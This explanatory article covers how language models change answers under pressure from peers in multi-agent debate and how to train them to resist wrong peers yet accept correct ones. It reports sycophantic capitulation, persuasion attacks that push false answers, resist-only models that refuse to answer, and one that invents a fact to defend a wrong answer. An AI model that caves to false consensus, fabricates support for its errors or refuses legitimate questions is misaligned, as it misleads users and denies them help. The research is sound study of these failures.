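# Training language models to resist peer pressure while staying persuadable by sound arguments

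## The problem: two ways to change an answer, and how they are counted

A large language model's answer is affected by everything in its context, including what other models have written there. Developers use this in multi-agent debate, where several models, or several copies of one model, answer a question separately, read each other's answers and then answer again, so that one model can catch another's mistake. A model's peers are the other models in the debate.

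The same exchange can also spread mistakes. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied debates over logic puzzles whose characters are knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth. Violet's and Rachel's statements are either both true or both false, so Olivia's is false, and the remaining clues show that she is a knave.

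Suppose the correct answer to a puzzle is "knave". If a model answers "knave", sees two peers answer "knight", and switches, that is a harmful flip, a change from a correct answer to a wrong one. If the model first answers "knight", reads a peer's remark that Violet's and Rachel's statements are either both true or both false, and switches to "knave", that is a beneficial flip. In both cases the model gives up its own answer for a peer's, so a training method that simply discourages switching will suppress both.

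### Why assistants tend to agree

Part of the tendency probably comes from how developers train assistants. They ask people which of two replies is better and train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. If those people prefer agreement, the training rewards it whether or not the facts support it, and the model becomes sycophantic, meaning that it fits its answers to the views of the person it is talking to. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) extends this explanation from users to peers. The extension is plausible because a peer's answer often reaches the model through the same channel as a user's message. In *Geometric Parrots*, for instance, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) pasted the peers' replies into the user's turn. But the extension remains an inference, because Bertalanič and Fortuna ran their debates with finished instruction-following models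 and so could not isolate the effect of preference training.

### Three ways to train against it

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a dialogue x and a reply y to imitate, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to that reply. The data contain only replies to imitate. If the assistant keeps its answer in all of them, the model learns to keep its answer, and nothing in the loss ties this behaviour to the peers being wrong.

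Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds a reply to avoid. Each training item is a preference pair: a dialogue x with a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻. A frozen copy of the model from before training, π_ref, serves as the point of comparison, and training lowers

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its frozen copy. The square bracket measures how far training has raised the better reply relative to the worse one. It starts at zero, where the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β · bracket), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12 when β times the bracket reaches 2, so a pair that the model already separates widely changes it little. The loss depends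 only on the difference between the two replies, so it can fall even while the better reply becomes less probable, provided the worse one drops faster.

For peer pressure, one reply in the pair keeps the original answer and the other adopts the peers' answer. The better reply depends on who was right, and the model is trained on both cases only if the developer includes dialogues of each kind.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no ready-made replies. It is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes G answers to the same prompt, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes how each one compares with its group:

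a_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the group sampled for the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A cap limits how far one update can go, and there is usually a penalty for drifting from the original model. Under an outcome reward, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If two of eight sampled answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. This is an obstacle under peer pressure because a model that always gives in to unanimous wrong peers never produces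 a resisting answer that the reward could reinforce.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it doesn't directly reward firmness or openness. If developers put peers' answers into the prompt, as the KAIROS benchmark does, the mix of right and wrong peers determines whether firmness or openness gets more reward.

### Resistance, acceptance and accuracy after discussion

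Judging any of these methods takes two numbers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that a single flip rate counts corrections and capitulations alike. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) therefore scores models separately on the questions they first got right and the questions they first got wrong. Resistance, R, is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps after hearing its peers, so the rate of harmful flips is 1 − R. Acceptance, U, which Hussain and Nielbo call receptivity, is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects, which is also the rate of beneficial flips.

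Let p be the model's accuracy before the discussion. Its final answer is correct if it was right and stayed right, which happens on a share pR of all questions, or if it was wrong and became right, which happens on a share (1 − p)U. Accuracy after the discussion is the sum:

A' = pR + (1 − p)U

Subtracting p gives the net effect of the discussion, A' − p = (1 − p)U − p(1 − R). The net effect is zero when (1 − p)U = p(1 − R), that is, when beneficial and harmful flips are equal in number. Three invented models, all with p = 0.70, show how much the net effect can vary.

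| Model | R | U | Kept right, pR | Made right, (1 − p)U | A' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.150 | 0.57 |
| Stubborn | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.686 | 0.015 | 0.70 |
| Balanced | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.180 | 0.775 |

The yielding model corrects half of its mistakes and still loses 13 points of accuracy, because it started with many more correct answers than wrong ones. The stubborn model neither loses nor gains accuracy from its peers, a result that some training methods also produce. To break even, a model with accuracy p must gain p/(1 − p) points of acceptance for each point of resistance it loses. That is 2.3 points at 70% accuracy and 9 points at 90%, so lost resistance becomes harder to offset as models improve.

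Both rates, however, depend on the peers' answers as well as on the model, so they can change even when the model does not. A model cannot adopt a correct answer that no peer gives. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of five GPT-4o agents on multiple-choice questions and examined 1,811 cases in which an agent was wrong and kept its answer when it looked at the question again alone. In 49% of those cases no peer had the correct answer, and in only 11% did most peers have it. When the researchers set the peers' answers, final accuracy was 5.6% with none of four peers correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

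### How far unanimous peers move a model

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, June 2026) measured changes in both directions in one experiment. Four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. Each model then saw short messages from six simulated peers and answered again, with its first answer still in the chat. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the unanimous conditions, all six gave either the correct answer or the same wrong one.

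Peers who were unanimously wrong raised harmful revision (1 − R) from 15.6% in the mixed condition to 62.9%. Peers who were unanimously right raised beneficial revision (U) from 32.7% to 51.5%. The first increase is 47.3 points and the second is 18.8, which explains the paper's title.

The simulated peers gave answers without reasons, in one-line messages such as "I go with (B)". Qu and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the gap, because a bare vote can make a model doubt a correct answer but gives it little help with a question it could not solve. They add that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably the harder ones. The lack of reasons also limits what the acceptance figure can show. A model that switches to the correct option because six peers chose it has deferred to a majority that happened to be right, rather than accepted a sound argument. *Sycophancy Suppression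 Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) draws this distinction in its definitions, counting a harmful change when the pushback contains no new information and a beneficial one when the model receives relevant evidence.

The comparison is also uneven because the mixed group already gave the correct answer three votes and no wrong answer more than one, so moving to six wrong votes is a bigger change than moving to six right ones. The averages also combine models that responded very differently. Harmful revision rose from 4.1% to 95.5% in Qwen2.5-7B but only from 10.5% to 18.4% in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral-7B, beneficial revision rose more than harmful revision, by 15.5 points compared with 9.6.

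### Flips that no peer caused

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) found practically equal increases in harmful and beneficial revision when peer answers were compared with a baseline without peers. The study tested six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the same question pool, with a control prompt that only asked the model to double-check its answer. Six wrong answers under labels such as "Person 1" raised harmful revision from 10.3% to 57.4%, an increase of 47.1 points. Six correct ones raised beneficial revision from 7.6% to 55.5%, an increase of 47.9 points. The two studies used different models and different ways of reading their answers, so this does not overturn the earlier result, but it is good reason not to treat "easier to mislead" as a general law.

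Yielding to peers can lower a model's accuracy even when it flips at the same rate toward right and wrong answers. Suppose the peers are always unanimous, are right on a share q of questions, and make their errors independently of the model's. If we ignore the flips that occur when peers agree with a correct model or share its mistake, the model's accuracy p stays the same when q(1 − p)U = (1 − q)p(1 − R), with U measured against right peers and R against wrong ones. When the two flip rates, U and 1 − R, are equal, this reduces to q = p, so deferring raises accuracy only if the peers are more accurate than the model. With the rates that Qu and colleagues found, a model with 70% accuracy would need peers who are right about 74% of the time to avoid losing accuracy.

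The 10.3% in the control matters because a language model may change its answer just because the prompt asks for it twice. Without a control, researchers will attribute that change to the peers. On questions where the five agents disagreed, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers on a second look with no peer information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9%, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Disputed questions push these rates up because the model wavers on them anyway. The wording of the request also matters. In a separate check on a hard science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt neutrally asked it to answer again and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider.

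Some of the changes agents make alone are improvements. In the same experiment, individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone, and to 45.9% when they could read their peers' full reasoning. Majority-vote accuracy over all the questions was 77.35% in both cases. Comparing the debate only with the first round of answers would attribute to peers some improvement that agents also achieved by reconsidering alone.

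According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), peers affect which way models change their answers more than how often they change them. In its experiments with models acting as judges, most of the volume of changed verdicts remained when the models took a second look without peers. The share of changed verdicts ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6, and the models' ranking by this share stayed almost exactly the same when the experimenters replaced the peers' opinions with random ones. How readily a model changes its verdict seems to be partly a stable trait of the model.

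Hu and Qu then tested the effect of a peer's answer without the peer. They inserted six lines that asserted a wrong option ("The answer is B") and named no speaker. Harmful revision reached 66.5%, compared with 19.7% after six lines of neutral reminders. Attributing the same wrong answer to a panel of expert professors raised the rate to 79.4%, while plain "Person" labels produced a lower rate than no label. The text had to name a real option to have this effect, as asserting a nonexistent option E produced only 15.2%. At least in these small models, much of what researchers describe as peer pressure is the effect of an answer being repeated in the context. This also weakens the explanation that models give in because they were trained to be agreeable, since the unattributed lines gave them nobody to agree with.

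### How current models behave under peer pressure

Larger and newer models still change their answers under peer pressure, and they do so much more often on tasks where they are less able to check an answer themselves. Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026, against four peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Of the questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% in MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 54.8% in GPQA (hard science questions) and 71.0% in SimpleQA (isolated facts). Acceptance rose in the same order, from 59.6% to 70.0% to 94.3%.

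Lucky guesses inflate the two multiple-choice figures, because a model is more likely to abandon an answer it guessed. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also counted reversals among only the answers that a model had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer. Four peers still reversed 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. A model's accuracy, but not its size, predicted how well it resisted wrong peers. Those peers were less persuasive when they sounded confident than when they stated their answer plainly, and slightly more persuasive when they added a one-line reason.

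*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a much lower rate of 13.3% for 12 open-weight models facing seven unanimous wrong peers across nine tasks, some of them easy. The rate fell to 6.7% when the models reasoned step by step. It was 16.7% when the peers supposedly belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they supposedly belonged to another.

The fullest evidence on commercial models comes from Jawaid and colleagues, who in September 2026 tested ten hosted models that read images, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers showed each model either the real answers and justifications of three other models or three invented peers who agreed on an answer that contradicted its own. A program generated each image and its correct answer, so the researchers could sort every flip without human judgement. They then subtracted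 the flips that occurred in a control without peers.

Real peers did more good than harm. They raised the correction of wrong answers by 8.7 to 34.9 points in all ten models, while the extra loss of correct answers was indistinguishable from zero in five models and exceeded ten points in only one. Scripted peers who all gave the same answer caused more harmful flips than real peers in every model. Real peers often disagree among themselves and are not scripted to contradict the model, so experiments with scripted majorities probably overstate the danger of an ordinary debate, though they are still a fair test of what happens when a whole group shares an error. Jawaid and colleagues ran nearly all the models with extended reasoning off or set low, which may have made them easier to sway than they would be in careful use.

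The same tests show why a low rate of harmful flips is weak evidence of good judgement. When a user asserted an answer with no peers involved, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up the fewest correct answers of the ten models, but it also accepted the fewest corrections. Grok 4.6 held its correct answers about as well and accepted substantially more corrections.

The newest models in this literature appear in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and three others. Each model first filled a blank in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between words after reading that other participants had all picked the one it favoured less. With ten participants, the models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if it was among the words they had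 used themselves, 30 points more often if it was an unfamiliar word of nearly the same meaning, and no more often if its meaning was distant. Several words can fit such a blank, so these shifts are neither harmful nor beneficial flips, and the sample is only ten sentences. But if the pattern holds for questions with one correct answer, wrong peers would sway models most when their answer is nearly right.

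Prompt instructions have usually improved one of the two rates and worsened the other. Qu and colleagues had the model reflect on the conversation before settling on its answer. Harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer, but beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when they all gave the right one. The reflection mostly made the model return to its first answer. Hussain and Nielbo found one exception, on the MMLU subjects whose answers can be worked out, such as mathematics. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6 on those subjects. On GPQA and SimpleQA, the same instruction raised resistance but lowered acceptance.

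## Building training dialogues that contain both right and wrong peers

Teaching a model to resist wrong peers and accept right ones requires training dialogues with both. If the dialogues contain equal numbers of each, always switching answers and never switching both fail on half of them, so the model has to base its decision on something else.

Researchers have built these dialogues in two main ways. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, let two models argue and then sorted their replies, a method they call Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT). Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, wrote the peer's side of each dialogue in advance.

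### How PBT builds a tree of debates

PBT starts with questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with reference answers. Two small models, Mistral-7B-v0.2-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss each question. The researchers used two different models to get more varied answers, since two copies of the same model would often make the same mistake and so not disagree.

Each model first answers without seeing the other's answer. This step proved necessary because a model that spoke second generally adopted the first model's answer, even when it would have answered differently alone. PBT is meant to correct this tendency, which would otherwise have left the dataset with few disagreements.

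The models then take turns as persuader and persuadee. The persuader has separate prompts for arguing from logic, appealing to emotion and establishing its credibility, and the persuadee has separate prompts for being accepting and being resistant. A model writes one reply under each prompt for its role, so the discussion branches at every turn. Each reply responds only to earlier messages on its own branch. The researchers use another prompt, with a few worked examples, to extract the answer from each reply. A branch ends when the two models agree or after four turns. The first two turns are the models' independent answers, so only the third and fourth respond to a peer.

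PBT uses one of its prompts to elicit resistance, so it can collect resisting replies even from a model that would otherwise always give in. With such a model, GRPO has no resisting replies to reinforce. The researchers then use the reference answers to decide which replies to prefer.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Each reply y in the tree receives a score:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′), summed over the children y′ of y

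Here correct(y) is 1 if the answer in reply y is among the reference answers and 0 otherwise, and the children of y are the replies directly after it. When the researchers pair two replies to the same dialogue, they treat the higher-scoring one as the better reply.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. The first model correctly answers Shirley Bassey, and the second answers Paul McCartney. At the third turn, the first model replies once under each persuadee prompt. Its accepting reply changes the answer to McCartney, which ends the branch with a score of 0. Its resistant reply keeps Bassey, and the second model responds in three ways. The response that claims expertise keeps McCartney and scores 0, while the emotional and logical responses change to Bassey and score 1 each. The resistant reply therefore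 scores 1 + (0 + 1 + 1) = 3.

This tree supplies both kinds of pair. The first model's two replies form a resistance pair, in which sticking with Bassey is better than conceding. The second model's replies form acceptance pairs, in which switching to Bassey is better than sticking with McCartney.

The score includes later replies because a turn can help a discussion without containing the correct answer. For example, a model might say only that it disagrees, then give the correct answer later.

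### How a wrong model can gain by holding out

The score works less well when the model choosing whether to hold or concede is wrong. Suppose the first model wrongly says McCartney and the second correctly says Bassey. If the first model concedes, it earns one point and the branch ends. If it insists on McCartney, that reply earns nothing itself, but the second model writes three more replies. If all three stay with Bassey, the wrong reply is credited with three points.

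| First model's opening answer | Its next reply | Own point | Points from the second model's replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassey (right) | Holds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bassey (right) | Concedes | 0 | None, branch ends | 0 |
| McCartney (wrong) | Holds | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| McCartney (wrong) | Concedes | 1 | None, branch ends | 1 |

More generally, let k be the number of the second model's three replies that are correct. A correct first model scores 1 + k for holding and 0 for conceding, so holding always scores higher, as it should. A wrong first model scores k for holding and 1 for conceding, so conceding scores higher only if k is zero. If the second model has a 0.8 probability of keeping its correct answer in each reply, independently of the others, holding scores higher than conceding in about 90% of such trees, the two tie in nearly all the rest, and conceding scores higher in fewer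 than 1%.

This happens because the formula counts every correct answer below a reply, whoever gave it, and because agreement ends a branch. A wrong model that holds out gets credit for its peer's correct answers, while one that concedes can't earn any further points. Dividing each total by the number of replies it covers would fix the ranking, since conceding would then score 1 and holding out at most 3/4. Counting the agreed answer again for each reply missing from the ended branch would also fix it, by raising the score for conceding to 4.

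The problem does not arise at the fourth turn, where no replies follow and the score depends only on whether the answer is correct. The acceptance pairs in the Bassey example come from that turn. The problem is also milder if the persuader speaks third, because the persuadee then writes only two replies. If one reply accepts the wrong answer and the other resists it, holding out and conceding each score one point.

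All of this is an inference from the published formula. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues do not discuss the case in the paper or its appendices, and their code may well exclude it. They say they want examples of correct models resisting persuasion and incorrect models accepting it, and code that kept only those would discard any pair that rewards a wrong model for keeping its answer. PBT also made the trained models better at both resisting and accepting persuasion, so such pairs are unlikely to have dominated the data. But the formula does not rule them out, and anyone who reuses it should check that no preferred reply defends a wrong answer.

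### Filtering and balancing the pairs

Before comparing scores, the researchers ask a separate language model whether the two replies give different answers. "Shirley Bassey" and "Ms. Bassey" are the same answer, but a check against a list of reference answers might accept one and reject the other. Without this filter, some pairs would teach the model being trained to prefer one way of writing a name over another.

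The filter also removes every pair in which both replies give the same answer but one argues for it better. PBT therefore directly trains a model only on which answer to give at a particular point in a discussion.

Resistance pairs are more common than acceptance pairs, so the researchers discard some to balance the training set. The scoring formula may partly cause the imbalance. At the third turn, a correct model that keeps its answer always outscores one that concedes, but a wrong model that concedes rarely outscores one that keeps its answer.

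The model first learns to imitate the better replies through supervised fine-tuning, and then DPO trains it on the pairs. A wrongly ranked pair would therefore mislead the model in both stages. The researchers chose the final version of the model by its performance on a separate balanced set of dialogues. They also used the training dialogues to train Llama-3.1-70B, which had not written any of them, so a developer can train a large model without running debates with it.

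### Scripted dialogues in DuET-PD

Tan and colleagues built their training data from DuET-PD, their test of how models respond to correct and misleading persuasion. It has 2,246 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,300 come from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects such as law and physics, and 946 come from SALAD-Bench, which covers safety. The researchers used half the questions for training and half for testing.

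The model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first answers each question alone. If its answer is right, a simulated peer argues for a wrong option over three turns. If its answer is wrong, the peer argues for the correct one. For the misleading dialogues, GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, chose the wrong option it rated most plausible.

The peer begins every message by asserting that its option is correct. In the simplest version, it repeats only this assertion each turn. In the other six, it adds a short appeal to evidence, logic, an expert, an authority, a positive emotion or a negative emotion. GPT-4o-mini wrote these appeals and then checked that each one argued for the intended option. About 1.4% failed the check, mostly misleading appeals on safety questions. Other models rewrote most of the failures, and the researchers edited the rest, fewer than 100, by hand.

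The training pairs contrast what the model did with what it should have done. At each turn, GPT-4o-mini writes an ideal reply to the peer. Its prompt gives the correct answer and instructs it either to refute the peer politely or to thank the peer and explain why the correction is right. One preference pair ranks this ideal reply above the model's original reply. The other ranks the correct option above the wrong one at the model's next choice. By then the dialogue contains the ideal reply, which argues for the correct option, so this pair partly trains the model to be consistent with what it has just said.

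Resist pairs come from misleading dialogues, and Relent pairs come from corrective ones. Baseline pairs reward a correct answer given before the peer has said anything. The full set, used for Holistic DPO, has 24,486 Resist pairs, 22,722 Relent pairs and 1,124 Baseline pairs. The numbers of Resist and Relent pairs are nearly equal without downsampling because the model happened to answer about half of the questions correctly.

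Each question yields 42 pairs, with two pairs per turn over three turns for each of seven kinds of message. Dividing the totals by 42 shows that the Resist pairs come from 583 questions and the Relent pairs from 541, which together account for all 1,124 training items. Each item appears with either a wrong peer or a right one, but not both.

A model could learn part of the intended behaviour from the topic alone, without judging the peer's answer. In the test half, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially answered 72% of the safety questions correctly but only 37% of the knowledge questions, and the researchers had split the data so that these rates would match in the training half. Training should therefore reward holding firm in roughly 72% of the safety dialogues and giving way in roughly 63% of the knowledge dialogues. The results are compatible with the model learning this shortcut, since after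 training it resisted wrong peers far more often on safety questions than on knowledge questions.

### What live and scripted debates can teach

In PBT, the peer's replies depend on what the model has said. The peer can answer an objection or change its answer, as it did twice in the Bassey example. DuET-PD uses appeals generated in advance, so a model that refutes the first appeal decisively faces the same second appeal as one that refutes it poorly. Such dialogues are good practice for withstanding persistence, but they contain no real exchange of arguments.

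Scripted dialogues give researchers more control than live debates. Every kind of appeal occurs with every question, and right and wrong peers use the same techniques, so neither confidence nor an emotional tone reveals which peer is right. In a live debate, a model that knows the answer may argue differently from one that is guessing, and a trained model could learn to rely on that difference. That would help as long as future peers argued the same way.

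Close matching has a drawback, however. One question in DuET-PD concerns the kind of variable that a functional analysis in psychology identifies. The appeals to evidence for the correct and wrong options each cite a study in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and the expert appeals quote a Dr. Jane Smith on one side and a Dr. John Smith on the other. A model has no way to look up these studies or experts, so it can only compare the two options with its existing knowledge. Training on such dialogues may teach it to rely on that knowledge more selectively, but it offers little practice in using evidence to reach a new conclusion. Tan and colleagues also did not have people rate how persuasive or natural the appeals were.

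The two methods also differ in who writes the replies that the model learns to prefer. In PBT, small models write both the better and the worse reply in a pair under different role prompts. In DuET-PD, GPT-4o-mini writes the ideal reply and Llama writes the one it replaces. These replies differ in style as well as content, so the training may partly teach Llama to sound like GPT-4o-mini. The pairs that compare only the chosen options avoid this problem.

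Open questions let a peer contribute something the model had not considered. A model that could not recall Shirley Bassey's name may still recognize it as correct when a peer mentions it. In a multiple-choice question, the correct option is visible from the start, so a peer can only endorse it or give a reason to choose it. But open answers are harder to grade. Unlike multiple-choice answers, they require PBT to use a prompt to extract each answer and another model to judge whether two answers differ, and mistakes at either step produce wrong training pairs.

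Neither method does much to address cases where both sides are wrong. In PBT, if two models defend different wrong answers and neither reaches the correct one, all of their replies score zero, so none can be preferred over another. In DuET-PD, a model that starts with a wrong answer always meets a peer with the correct one. The model could therefore learn to treat its own uncertainty as a reason to trust its peer, which would be a bad rule in a group whose members share a gap in knowledge. Adding dialogues in which the model and its peer hold different wrong answers, and the better reply rejects both, would test that rule.

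Both constructions also require a known correct answer, as does reinforcement learning on a benchmark such as KAIROS. PBT uses the answer after the debate to score the replies, while DuET-PD needs it beforehand to decide which side the peer should take and what the ideal reply should say. This restricts training to questions that someone has already settled. For the safety questions, the benchmark's designers decided which option was safe. One question asks how to open a bank account under a fake identity, and the "correct" option is to see a financial adviser. Holding firm on that question means refusing to help with fraud, which is a different skill from defending a fact.

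A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a sound argument. When the second model in the Bassey example gives up McCartney, one of its preferred replies gives the reason that Bassey is "much nicer". The reply gets its point because the name is right. DuET-PD likewise rewards a model for accepting a correct answer whether the peer supports it with logic, an appeal to fear or no reason at all. Neither dataset rewards a model for rejecting a bad argument for a correct answer, so a model can do well on both by picking the more plausible answer and ignoring the arguments.

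## Preference training in one direction and in both

Researchers first trained models to stop giving in to users rather than peers, and the earliest tests of that training did not distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on claims that came with a user's opinion. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims (for instance, that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment), and the user, a fictional professor, agreed or disagreed with each one. The professor's view was unrelated to the truth, so a model could answer reliably only by ignoring it.

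One of their main tests used 2,500 false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly every sum when the user gave no opinion, but tended to agree with a sum if the user did. After training, the larger models rejected nearly all the sums again, whatever the user thought. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with all of them. Since every sum was false, a model that disagreed with everything would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement with correct sums. In preliminary trials, their models could not reliably recognize correct sums even without a user's opinion.

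In *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered classification questions, and a simulated user then challenged their answers without suggesting others, using a phrase such as "Are you sure?". The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Each still lost accuracy because it usually had more right answers to begin with, and because changing a wrong answer does not always produce the correct one.

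The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations. In half of them the model confirmed a correct answer, and in the other half it replaced a wrong answer with the correct one. This training was already balanced, but the model learned by imitating replies instead of from preference pairs. The best version lost 3.8 points of accuracy after a challenge, compared with 9.5 before fine-tuning. On the hardest tasks and challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, it lost 12.9 points instead of 26.5. Two versions fine-tuned on a single task did worse than the original model.

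For the fine-tuned models, Laban and colleagues report only the net change in accuracy. They point out that a model that never changes its answer would score a perfect zero on that measure. Their fine-tuned Mistral may have become better at recognizing its mistakes, or only less willing to change its answers. They suggested DPO as a next step. Most later work still treats sycophancy and stubbornness separately, according to *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026).

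### Tests that reward only resistance

In their work on PBT, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three models on resistance pairs alone, on acceptance pairs alone, and on a balance of both, repeating each training run with three random seeds. They gave the resist-only models no more pairs than the accept-only ones, so extra data does not explain the resist-only models' results. But they chose the final version of each one-sided model by its score on one-sided dialogues, which may have pushed these models further in the direction they were trained.

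The first test used FARM, a dataset that pairs questions with false answers. An adversary argues for the false answer over several rounds, and the score is the share of cases in which the model adopts it. Without the additional training, Llama-3.1-70B adopted the false answer in 60.8% of cases. Accept-only training raised the figure to 85.8%, while resist-only training lowered it to 15.1% and PBT lowered it to 22.7%.

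The resist-only runs varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 13.6 points compared with 4.0 for PBT. On one set of questions, the adversary misled the three resist-only models 22.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.1 points. This is possible only if it almost never misled two of the models and misled the third about 65% of the time.

PBT helped the smaller models less. The average fell from 54.4% to 38.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 44.0% to 41.8% in Mistral-7B, a change within the spread between runs. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, PBT made both small models easier to mislead, raising the rate from 31.1% to 55.2% in Mistral-7B and from 32.8% to 44.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Small models may rate popular misconceptions as plausible, but the researchers did not investigate this.

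For the second test, they answered each of the model's replies to 1,000 trivia questions with "I don't think so. Are you sure?". The accuracy of untrained Llama-3.1-70B fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After PBT, accuracy stayed at about 73%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The resist-only model's accuracy also barely changed, from 43.9% to 43.5%, but it started 29 points below the untrained model's. Some resist-only runs had produced a model that refused to answer questions, and the standard deviation of the resist-only model's initial accuracy was 27.8 points. Judged only by the net change in accuracy, as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, the resist-only model would look nearly perfect.

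PBT reduced the smaller models' losses from more than 20 points to less than 3, but it also lowered their initial accuracy, from 61.6% to 54.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.5% to 50.0% in Mistral-7B. Oddly, accept-only training also made all three models steadier when challenged with "Are you sure?" Accept-only Llama-3.1-8B had slightly higher final accuracy than the PBT version, at 54.2% compared with 52.4%. One possible reason is that accept-only training teaches a model to adopt a peer's answer, and this challenge doesn't include one.

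### A test on which stubbornness scores 50%

A model that never changes its answer scores well on FARM and "Are you sure?", but not on the third test. In half of that test's dialogues, the model's earlier turns contain the correct answer and a peer argues for a wrong one. In the other half, the earlier turns contain a wrong answer and the peer has the correct one. Accuracy on the first half measures resistance, and accuracy on the second measures acceptance.

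A model that always holds its answer, always yields to its peers, or switches at random at any rate would average 50% here. Only an average above 50% shows that the model treats right and wrong peers differently.

| Model | Training | Resistance | Acceptance | Average (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 45.4 ± 0.0 |
| | Accept-only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 41.7 ± 1.4 |
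| | Resist-only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 43.6 ± 7.4 |
| | PBT | 53.0 | 59.2 | 56.1 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 43.2 ± 0.0 |
| | Accept-only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 42.5 ± 7.5 |
| | Resist-only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 37.1 ± 3.7 |
| | PBT | 61.7 | 60.2 | 61.0 ± 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 ± 0.2 |
| | Accept-only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 ± 8.0 |
| | Resist-only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 ± 11.3 |
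| | PBT | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 ± 2.7 |

The two small models started below the line, so they did worse than a fixed rule would have. PBT raised their scores to 56.1% and 61.0%, not far above the line, and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 58.0% to 74.6%.

After resist-only training, every model scored below 50%. A model that never changed its answer would score exactly 50%, so something else must have lowered the scores, probably refusals and replies that gave some third answer. In the 70B model, average resistance fell slightly, even though the training was meant to raise it, and acceptance fell from 61.5% to 13.7%.

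In one published example, the resist-only model defends a wrong answer with a made-up fact. The question was who, apart from Geoff Hurst, scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. When a peer correctly names Martin Peters, the model replies that the Peters goal was really an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller.

Accept-only training raised acceptance only in the 70B model, by 4.7 points, and lowered that model's resistance by 12.8 points. Acceptance fell slightly in the two small models, which already gave way most of the time.

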